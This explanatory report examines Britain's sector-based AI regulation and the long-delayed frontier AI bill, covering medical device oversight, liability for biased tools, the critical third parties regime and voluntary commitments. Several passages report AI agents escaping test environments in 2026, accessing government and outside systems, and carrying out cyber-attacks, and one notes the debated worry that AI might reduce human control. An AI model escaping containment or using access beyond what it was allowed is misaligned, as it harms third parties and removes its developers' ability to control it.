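# Legislation for the most powerful AI models within a sector-based, principles-based regime

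## How sector-based AI regulation works and what frontier legislation would add

Under sector-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), the authorities that already supervise medicine, finance, communications and other fields also regulate AI within them, judging it by its use. Software that sorts hospital patients may work much like software that sorts holiday photographs, but its mistakes can kill someone. Britain is the main example of this approach. Since 2023, a number of researchers and politicians there have argued for adding a narrow statute, usually called frontier legislation, that would place binding duties on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Labour government promised such a law in July 2024. It had not introduced one by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

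### The British regime

The preference for regulating AI at the point of use predates today's chatbots. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to 2017 and 2018, when the Royal Society argued against any overarching regulation of machine learning and a House of Lords committee judged existing rules sufficient. A national strategy in 2021 kept that position but promised to consider removing some existing rules and, as another alternative, writing new ones that would apply across all sectors. By July 2022 ministers had decided to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

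The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the full design in March 2023. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a formal statement of government policy, and it gives existing regulators five principles to apply to AI in their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and resist attack, and the organisations responsible for them should keep assessing the risks for as long as the systems exist.
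- Appropriate transparency and explainability: regulators and affected people should have enough information about when a system is in use and how it reaches its results. How much is enough depends on the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in a market.
- Accountability and governance: some identifiable organisation should answer for the system at each stage, from design to use.
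- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. The white paper created no new legal route for doing so.

None of these principles has statutory force, so breaching the fairness principle is not in itself unlawful, whereas breaching the Equality Act is. Regulators apply the principles through laws they already enforce. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, explains what fair processing of personal data means for an AI system. Ofcom can do something similar for communications, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for medicines and medical devices. A British company that uses AI is therefore subject to many laws, although very few of them mention AI.

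DSIT expected to later introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Some regulators had complained that they lacked a legal basis for considering them. The duty would have bound regulators, not companies, and a regulator that considered a principle and found it irrelevant to its sector would have complied. DSIT reserved the right to drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked. In February 2024 it kept that arrangement for the time being and said it would keep the question under review.

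The argument for regulating by sector rests on the claim that risk depends on use. In DSIT's examples, a program that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is not dangerous even in critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop does not need the rules that would suit the same chatbot in a diagnostic clinic. A regulator that knows the sector can tell such cases apart. It can also weigh what is lost when a useful tool goes unused, which a law aimed at the technology in general would tend to miss. For the same reason, DSIT declined to set up a new AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and get in the way of existing expert bodies. It also avoided a strict legal definition of AI. Regulators were to look for two characteristics, adaptivity (the system infers patterns from data in ways its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (it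 can act without a person's continuing control).

Ministers knew that regulators' responsibilities overlap, that some risks fall between two regulators, and that expertise is uneven. In its response to the public consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), DSIT set aside £10 million to build up regulators' skills, began to set up a central team to monitor risks across the economy, and asked 14 bodies, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. Critics thought the whole design was too weak. Ritchie and colleagues quote the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who expected "toothless exhortation" from the sector regulators and no regulation of AI development where no regulator existed.

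### One diagnostic tool and its regulators

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours. Because the program has a medical purpose, the law treats it as a medical device, and the MHRA becomes the main regulator. The device's risk class determines what the company must do before selling it. For most devices in the lowest class, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules, while for higher classes an outside body has to check. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, the MHRA can require the removal of an unsafe device from the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution.

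Other bodies are involved at other stages. The ICO and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, have an interest in how the company obtained and handled the thousands of patients' scans it needed to train the program. If a hospital took part in a trial, the rules on health research may apply, although the Health Research Authority has asked for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). If the program misses more tumours in patients from ethnic minorities, a risk that Rough mentions for diagnostic tools in general, the Equality Act 2010 becomes relevant, as does the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence may advise the health service on whether to buy the program, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospitals in England that use it.

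Many bodies oversee AI in health, but each has a recognisable question to ask about a particular product with a stated purpose and a known manufacturer. The MHRA was also among the regulators that moved early, starting a programme of work on software and AI in medical devices in 2021, before the white paper.

Even so, many of the people closest to the system doubt that it is adequate. The MHRA set up an independent commission on the subject in September 2025, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the 761 responses to its call for evidence disagreed that the present framework is sufficient. Dissatisfied people were probably more likely to respond, so the figure is no guide to opinion across the health service. The detailed complaints are more useful. ABHI, the trade association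 for health technology companies, argued in its response that the MHRA's enforcement methods suit physical devices, which fail visibly, better than software, which fails by misleading a doctor or slowly losing accuracy. It added that enforcement had been especially hard to see among devices that manufacturers certify themselves. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from the industry that would be subject to stricter enforcement.

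The commission reported in September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises its main proposals: staged authorisation, under which a new model would first work under close supervision; continuous monitoring of AI devices in use; a public source of safety information about each device; and stronger enforcement powers. The remit of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) also covered clinical practice and how hospitals govern their use of AI. The government has yet to say which recommendations it accepts. The MHRA also tests regulatory problems on real products in a small programme called the AI Airlock. The Department of Health and Social Care is providing £1.2 million a year for the programme until 2029, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). A sector regime can therefore tighten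 its rules a good deal without a general law on AI, though these proposals concern only AI in healthcare.

### Models, systems, developers and deployers

The company might then add a feature that drafts the radiologist's report, using a large language model rented from another firm, perhaps in California. The hospital would still see one product, but it would contain two quite different systems.

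A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, trained to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the product built around the model, with an interface, a database, filters and instructions. The MHRA examines the system. The same model may be part of thousands of other systems at the same time, including tutoring programs, recruitment tools and the model maker's own chatbot. DSIT noted in 2024 that these systems fall under many different regulators.

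A developer trains the model and a deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. DSIT's glossary also counts as developers those who adapt or combine models built by others, which would include the scan company, but the debate on frontier legislation is mostly about the firms that train the largest models from scratch. DSIT calls these models "highly capable general-purpose AI". The more common term is frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model when better ones appear. A program that excels at one scientific task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, is a narrow model and falls outside the definition.

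Lawmakers need some way to tell which models belong to the frontier, and the measure they have most often chosen is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much: 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips, working together without a pause, would need less than twelve days. (FLOP is a quantity of work. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

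### Two meanings of "principles-based"

The phrase "principles-based" has two meanings in this debate, which causes some confusion. It can describe a regime, such as the British one, in which the government sets broad aims without a detailed AI statute and lets regulators interpret them in each sector. It can also describe a way of drafting legal duties. One statute might require a developer to keep the risk of catastrophic misuse acceptably low but let the developer choose the tests and safeguards, subject to a regulator's judgement. Another might list the required tests, dates and forms. Lawyers would call the first statute principles-based and the second prescriptive, but both are binding, and a company could be fined under either.

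Someone can want a principles-based law for frontier models and also think that principles without a law are too weak. Ritchie and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, hold roughly this view and propose a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. DSIT took a similar view in 2024, when it wrote that any new obligations would make the developers of the most capable systems adhere to the white paper's principles. Aims such as safety and accountability would then change from guidance to law for those companies.

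### The frontier layer and its alternatives

DSIT still thought in its 2024 response that regulating use was more effective for the large majority of AI systems. But it made a case for future binding requirements on the small number of organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose systems, because a single flaw in such a model could do harm in many sectors at once while no one regulator was responsible for the model. The obligations it had in mind included transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, already examines frontier models, but it is not a regulator and needs developers' agreement to access them.

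In the hospital example, the new law would place no duties on the scan company, which would still answer to the MHRA and the ICO. The California firm's duties would begin when it trained the model and prepared to release it, whether or not any hospital ever used it. Ritchie and colleagues describe this narrow scope as the idea's original attraction, because governments could regulate a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. They also record early objections that such rules would concentrate power in a few hands and direct effort towards speculative dangers.

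A comprehensive law such as the European Union's AI Act covers much more. The Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, forbids some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for a list of high-risk uses, and requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots. As adopted, it put many AI medical devices in the high-risk group, so a European maker of the scan program would face duties under both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. During the negotiations, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, lawmakers also added a frontier layer of special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a group they initially defined as models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Both the European law and the British proposal would therefore bind the largest developers, and they differ mainly in how they treat everyone else. California chose the narrower course in 2025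 with a statute aimed at large frontier developers, which shows that a legislature can regulate them without first passing a general law on AI.

The remaining option is to pass no new law and rely on sector regulators, voluntary promises by developers and government testing. Britain still does this in practice, although Rough points out that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power when she wrote.

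Japan and Australia, which also regulate AI lightly, have taken different routes. Japan's parliament passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, which set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the Act provides for no fines, and the binding rules remain in ordinary law and sector law. Australia at first moved closer to the European model. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. The National AI Plan of December 2025 set these aside in favour of existing laws and regulators, along with a new AI safety institute. The guardrails were far broader than the British plan because they would have applied to ordinary businesses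 that used AI in high-risk settings, so their withdrawal is weak evidence of whether a law for a handful of developers would meet the same resistance.

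## Risks that sector regulators can and cannot reach

The argument for a law aimed at a few developers depends on how far existing regulators can already hold them to account. In its February 2024 response, DSIT concluded that the present arrangement may leave serious risks uncovered, partly because a flaw in one model could spread across sectors without being any one regulator's responsibility. It added that organisations using a model often cannot find or repair a fault that arose in training.

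### One fault in several sectors

DSIT's example is a biased model that supports automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. Hospitals might use it to decide which referrals are urgent, and employers might use it to sort job applications. If the model underrates people from one ethnic group, both services may discriminate against them. The MHRA might notice the problem in the hospital product, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission might notice it in another company's recruitment product. Neither regulator would be responsible for finding out whether the two problems shared a cause, or have clear authority to make the model's developer fix it.

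Deployers are badly placed to reduce these risks. A hospital can test whether a tool works on its own patients, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and it will not discover behaviour it never thought to test for. Developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it, as DSIT pointed out, but they can run tests during training and change the model afterwards. DSIT therefore thought that new responsibilities for developers "may more effectively address risks" than further rules for their customers.

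The gap is only partial. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that his office's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, "from model training at one end" to smartphone apps at the other. The Competition and Markets Authority considers that competition and consumer law apply to developers as well as deployers. Another witness argued, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that AI developers are already subject to data protection and equality law, and that AI is no different from older statistical methods in this respect.

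Each of these powers concerns one aspect of what a developer does. The ICO, for example, can ask whether a company handled personal data fairly when it trained a model, but it has no reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power station. DSIT claimed that the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems have the "least clear legal responsibilities", not that they have none. It thought narrow systems, such as the tumour-marking program, were more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit, however capable they were.

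### Liability for a biased recruitment tool

DSIT illustrated the problem with a fictional case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, shortlists job applicants with an off-the-shelf tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. When the recruiting manager cannot satisfactorily explain the rejection, she brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation finds that the tool discriminates. Quantum had built it on a foundation model (a large model that other companies adapt to their own purposes), which a company outside the UK had trained on biased historic employment data.

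Ms Smith could most easily bring a claim against Count Your Pennies. The law commonly places liability on the last company in the chain, and equality law in particular makes it difficult to hold any other company liable. The firm is also a data controller because it decides how and why to use her personal data, so the ICO can act against it for using the data unfairly or unlawfully. However, the firm knows less about the tool than anyone else in the chain. It can check the shortlists for signs of bias or stop using the tool, but it cannot correct the model.

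Quantum would be liable under equality law if it had acted as the accountancy firm's agent in the legal sense. It might also be liable for breach of contract if it had promised to comply with equality law, or for negligence if it had breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. None of these is likely to be easy to prove. For example, an accountancy firm that buys standard software will usually get the seller's standard terms, and it has little power to demand a promise the seller would rather not make.

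The foundation model's developer is harder still to reach. It has no contract with Ms Smith or with Count Your Pennies, and some British laws apply only to companies based in the UK. She could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that a foreign company she had never dealt with owed her a duty of care. She would also have to show that the model's training data caused her rejection, not an adjustment by Quantum or a setting the recruiting manager chose. The investigation in DSIT's story establishes the cause, but a real one might not.

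DSIT saw two problems with this arrangement. The companies best able to prevent the harm have little incentive to do so, and other companies may hesitate to buy AI tools if they will be held responsible for faults they cannot see. The second problem concerns growth, and DSIT headed the example "Liability as a barrier to AI adoption". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of the people harmed. It finds that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and in a worse position to identify risks.

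The example is hypothetical, and it mainly supports a change in liability law rather than frontier legislation. Parliament could give Ms Smith or her would-be employer a claim against the developer without requiring any safety tests, while a statute confined to catastrophic risks would not help her. The duties DSIT had in mind in 2024 were wide enough to help, since they might have included action against unfair bias before or after training, but a narrower bill on security might not be. The human rights committee wants something broader than either, with a general AI bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers.

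### Harms without a sector or a deployer

Count Your Pennies is a British company that a regulator can find, but some harms involve no such company. A criminal may use a general-purpose model to find a weakness in an organisation's computers, write the code that exploits it and run the attack. He is the model's user, but he will not follow Ofcom's guidance. DSIT worried that AI would let less skilled attackers carry out larger attacks, and it also mentioned the use of AI to design weapons.

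Existing law applies to both the attacker and the organisations attacked. Hacking is a crime whatever tools the hacker uses, and DSIT was reviewing in 2024 whether the criminal law covered AI-enabled offences well enough. Sector regulators can also require banks or hospitals to protect their systems. But prosecution is of limited use against someone who is anonymous or abroad, and defenders have to protect every system because an attacker needs only one way in. The developer, unlike the police or the victim, can test the model for dangerous abilities before release and then restrict them or watch for abuse.

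In late 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government was treating a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November alone than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. However, investigators had not established who attacked the department, and the rise in reports may partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. It is also not known whether the attackers used a model that a British law on developers would have covered. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States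 and China, and that models anyone can download are difficult to control after release.

A developer can also cause harm before it sells or releases a model. Companies now train models to act as agents, which run programs and operate other computers to achieve a goal, and use unreleased models for their own research. An agent that escapes from a test can damage an outsider's systems. The Commons committee had in mind the 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. It lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants the new safeguards to apply while developers are still building their systems.

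General law may provide a remedy after harm has occurred. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyber-attacks by its own agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If he wins, it will be harder to say that developers are unaccountable for such accidents. But a judgment years later would not give a company guidance on how to contain its next agent, and the damage from a much larger accident might exceed what any company could pay.

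DSIT treated the most extreme version of this worry, that AI systems might act to reduce human control, as a matter of debate among experts. Whichever side is right, a rule that takes effect when a hospital or bank deploys a product will come too late to prevent an accident in a developer's own data centre. Misuse and accidents during development are therefore a better argument for frontier legislation than Ms Smith's job application.

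### Regulating uses instead of technology

Many computer scientists think that a law on AI models regulates the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in a statement to the US Senate that society wants safe medical devices, fair insurance and loan decisions, and self-driving cars that do not crash, and that it can write rules for these applications because it knows what it wants from each. The same does not hold for the underlying technology. In an article for TIME on SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have regulated frontier models, he compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. The motor's maker cannot know which of these a customer will build, and no AI provider can guarantee that nobody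 will misuse its model.

Ng's slogan was that safety is "a property of the application, not a property of the technology". Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* traces the idea to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who are usually far more sceptical about AI than Ng. For example, a model might write a polite email asking a colleague to open an attachment. Whether that email is harmless depends on the attachment, which the model may never see. Making the model refuse all such requests would annoy millions of office workers and barely hinder a fraudster, who could write the email himself.

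Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that the creator of a model can no more prevent every harmful use than the developer of a web browser or a word processor can (quoted in Willison, 2024). He expected that if the law made creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. Howard had already warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of models would probably fail and would concentrate power in a few hands. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

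Both men are right that it would be unreasonable to make a developer liable for every crime someone commits with its model. A developer facing such a rule would either withdraw useful products or ignore the rule. But a statute can require a developer to test the model, guard it against theft, keep agents inside their test environment, and report what goes wrong. The developer can do all of this without knowing what each customer will do. The email example is also less helpful for more advanced abilities. If a model can break into a well-defended network on its own, there is no attachment that might be harmless. Context still matters, because a security firm may have permission to test that network, but often only the developer is in a position to ask whether it does.

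Howard wanted binding rules on high-risk uses. Britain has such rules in medicine and finance but much less clearly in recruitment, so his argument does not defend the British regime as it stands. Following his advice might lead to a statute closer to the high-risk part of the EU's AI Act than to Britain's five principles, which have no statutory force.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI answer that a country need not choose between regulating a technology and regulating its use, since medicines and aircraft are already regulated at several stages. A drug company needs permission to test a drug on people, and later to sell it. Separate rules govern the factory, and doctors must still prescribe the drug properly. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design and check how the manufacturer builds it, how the airline maintains it and who flies it. They also certify engines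 separately from aircraft, which weakens the comparison with electric motors. An engine has many possible uses too, but authorities examine it by itself because a defect would affect every aircraft fitted with that engine.

In *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bronwyn Howell objects to the comparison between AI and medicines. She says a drug company has contracts with the people who will handle its product and can bring it to market under controlled conditions. An AI developer can test a model and publish the results, but no single company controls the whole chain of production and use. This is a good reason not to treat the developer as though it controlled the whole chain, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer out of regulation, because when control is divided, no deployer can manage the risks alone either.

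The analogy with medicines and aircraft is also limited because the science of testing AI models is much younger. Drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, and engineers know a good deal about how metal fails. In 2024, DSIT doubted that available techniques could justify calling any particular AI system "safe", so it did not ask the AI Safety Institute to do so. Medicines and aircraft make a good case for duties at more than one stage, but they do not show that a regulator could already run an approval system for models as reliable as the one for drugs.

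### Letting sector regulators supervise suppliers

Britain could also give sector regulators power over the suppliers of the companies they regulate, as it has already done in finance through the critical third parties regime. Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 because banks and insurers had come to depend on a few technology companies that no financial regulator supervised. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* illustrates the danger with a cloud services outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms at once.

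Under the regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then jointly supervise the supplier. They can gather information, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the requirements for designated suppliers, which include rehearsing emergencies, assessing their own performance, reporting incidents to regulators and customers, and submitting to reviews by outside experts. Banks remain responsible for the risks of using these suppliers.

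The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. All four publicly supported the regime's aims or promised to comply, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports. The designations help supporters of frontier legislation because they show that British regulators can place duties on a few named technology companies, including foreign ones, without regulating every software firm.

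None of the nine is primarily an AI model developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop models, but the Treasury's July announcement concerned their cloud services and did not mention AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and that financial firms already had to manage AI risks under existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

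Finance depends on AI from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. High-materiality systems are roughly those that matter most to the firm. The figure does not show how many of these systems use frontier models, since third-party AI could be a small fraud-detection program. If many rely on the same few models, designating the developers would make sense. Regulators could then ask what would happen to British banks if a model failed or disappeared.

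Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to block foreign users from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it had to cut off everyone. The US government had lifted its restrictions by July, and the British government later began to assess what losing access to new American models would cost. Under the critical third parties regime, regulators could have required a designated developer to plan for an interruption and help its customers prepare, but they could not have overruled the US government.

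The regime is useful mainly for keeping services running, which is its purpose. A model can run perfectly while it rejects Ms Smith or helps a criminal write malicious code. The rules cover only services that are systemic to finance, so they would not protect a hospital or a recruitment agency that used the same model. Nor would they cover a developer's training or internal experiments, unless these threatened a service that banks relied on. Designation also tends to come after financial firms have begun to depend on a service, but a new model could be dangerous on the day of its release, before any bank had bought it.

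Sector regulators can investigate risks other than outages. The Bank of England plans to test whether AI agents in financial markets might move together, a problem known as herding, Computer Weekly reports. If many traders' agents sold at once, they could cause a crash even if each sale was sensible on its own. The Bank is well qualified to study this because it understands the markets, and that knowledge would remain valuable under any law on frontier models.

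Ministers could copy the finance regime in health, energy and other sectors. A large developer might then have half a dozen supervisors, each asking about customers in its own sector, and would probably have to explain the same training run to all of them. Someone would need to coordinate the requests and decide who examined the model itself. If finance is a guide, the arrangement would also take time to build. Parliament passed the finance law in 2023, the regime came into force in January 2025, and the first supplier came under supervision a year and a half after that.

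## Voluntary commitments and the British test for legislating

In February 2024 DSIT made a case for binding requirements on frontier developers but did not propose a bill. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". Until then Britain would rely on voluntary commitments from the companies and on testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), and it was still relying on both in early December 2026.

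### Why the law was to come later

DSIT worried that a law passed too soon, even a narrow one, might fail to address the real risks, go out of date quickly or hold back useful innovation. The worry was reasonable, since the government admitted that it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. A statute might require tests for the wrong abilities, or define the models it covered by a feature that the next year's models lacked. Companies would then spend money complying with rules that made nobody safer until Parliament amended them.

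The government used voluntary measures partly to find out which rules were worth making compulsory. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the technology secretary asked seven frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The government published a guide to nine safety practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their parameters from theft. Leading companies also promised AISI priority access to their systems. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government, but it has no power to delay a release.

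DSIT saw that this arrangement might not last. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, so their commercial interests might not match the public's, and voluntary measures would be much harder to manage if more companies reached the frontier. It therefore set out the conditions under which it would consider legislation:

- Existing mitigations are no longer adequate.
- The government has identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
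- It is not sufficiently confident that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks effectively.
- It is confident that compulsory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Even if all five conditions held, DSIT promised only to consider a bill. A minister who does not want one can point to whichever condition looks weakest. DSIT attached no figures or dates to the conditions and named nobody outside government to judge them. The innovation condition is particularly hard to test before legislating, because the best evidence of how a rule affects innovation comes from having the rule. Britain can get some of that evidence from the EU and California, but only if it lets them legislate first.

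These conditions were the policy of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which lost office five months later. Labour came to power promising a law, which in principle settled whether one was needed, but its ministers have gone back to arguing in much the same terms about whether voluntary measures are enough.

### The cost of delay

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, replied to DSIT in the same week with *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*. Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson agreed with most of the plan but thought the government was moving too slowly. They argued that delay would allow existing harms to continue and new ones to appear, let other countries set the terms of regulation, and leave British businesses unsure what rules to expect. They added that information about AI would always be incomplete, and that a law would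 probably take several years to make even if work began at once, so waiting for certainty would delay it much further.

Whittlestone and colleagues complained that the conditions were too broad to work towards. For example, DSIT had not explained how it would decide whether companies were keeping their promises well enough. It had published ten groups of questions to settle, from which risks a law should cover to whether developers needed special rules on corporate governance. Whittlestone and colleagues thought most of these would never have full answers. They asked DSIT to say which ones it had to answer before committing to a law and which it could leave to the drafters.

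They wanted Parliament to start with measures that experts already largely agreed on. The law would require companies to report training runs above a certain size, keep the government informed about their risk assessments, and give AISI access to their models. They argued that voluntary agreements might break down over time and might also make the government too deferential to industry. If a company can withdraw access, AISI has a strong reason to avoid annoying it. Whittlestone was advising DSIT one day a week at the time, so she knew the officials' difficulties first-hand, but CLTR had also been arguing for such a law for some time.

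DSIT's fear of a badly aimed law looks sensible in hindsight. A statute drafted in 2024 would probably have concentrated on testing models around their release, because governments and companies had agreed to this at the summit. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests, and a rule about release would not have prevented that. But the duties CLTR wanted first would have suffered much less from this problem, because a government needs to have access to models and to learn of accidents promptly whatever the main danger turns out to be.

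### The British bill from 2024 to 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough recounts. The King's Speech later that month, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws, was more cautious: the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing such models.

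Westminster then expected a draft bill by the end of 2024, but none appeared, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article published in Computer Weekly in March 2026. The plan was repeatedly delayed in 2025, and a consultation that the government had signalled that autumn had still not opened by spring 2026. The article's writer, who had proposed his own AI bill, expected the next King's Speech to omit the subject too. By October 2026 there was still no bill. Ministers had only the power to make certain regulations on AI safety, under section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as Rough notes.

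In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told the Commons what the government was doing to ensure that companies developed AI responsibly, mentioning AISI, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use, but no bill, according to Westminster Brief. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and later brought Narayan into the Cabinet as AI minister. In August Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports. This was close to the position of February 2024, although Labour had since won an election on a firmer promise.

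Mondaq (2026) reports that in September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the resources needed to build it. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support. At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence.

Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there anyway. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating it. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed.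 If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

The claim would be a poor reason to avoid legislation even if it were correct. Most of the models that worry the government come from abroad, and British copyright law does little about training that takes place in California. Getty Images had to abandon its training claim against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The resulting model can still be used in Britain, and so can a model trained abroad that helps people attack British computers.

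Narayan sounded readier to act on 12 October, when he promised in a speech at Imperial College London to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The nearest legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Narayan planned amendments on identifying, reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, including near misses.

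Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found that the speech committed the government to little. She saw no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, and she suspected that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims. That would be a serious omission, because a water company could report that an agent had entered its systems but would not know why the agent had left its test environment or whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before.

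Some peers wanted to go further and let ministers, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that endangered essential services or human life. The government rejected these "kill-switch" amendments. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere, Mondaq reports. This is a fair objection to relying on a British shutdown power to control an American model, but it has less force when the dangerous system is in a British data centre.

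Two parliamentary committees, one of them reporting in November, had called for new AI legislation. In its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He said there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

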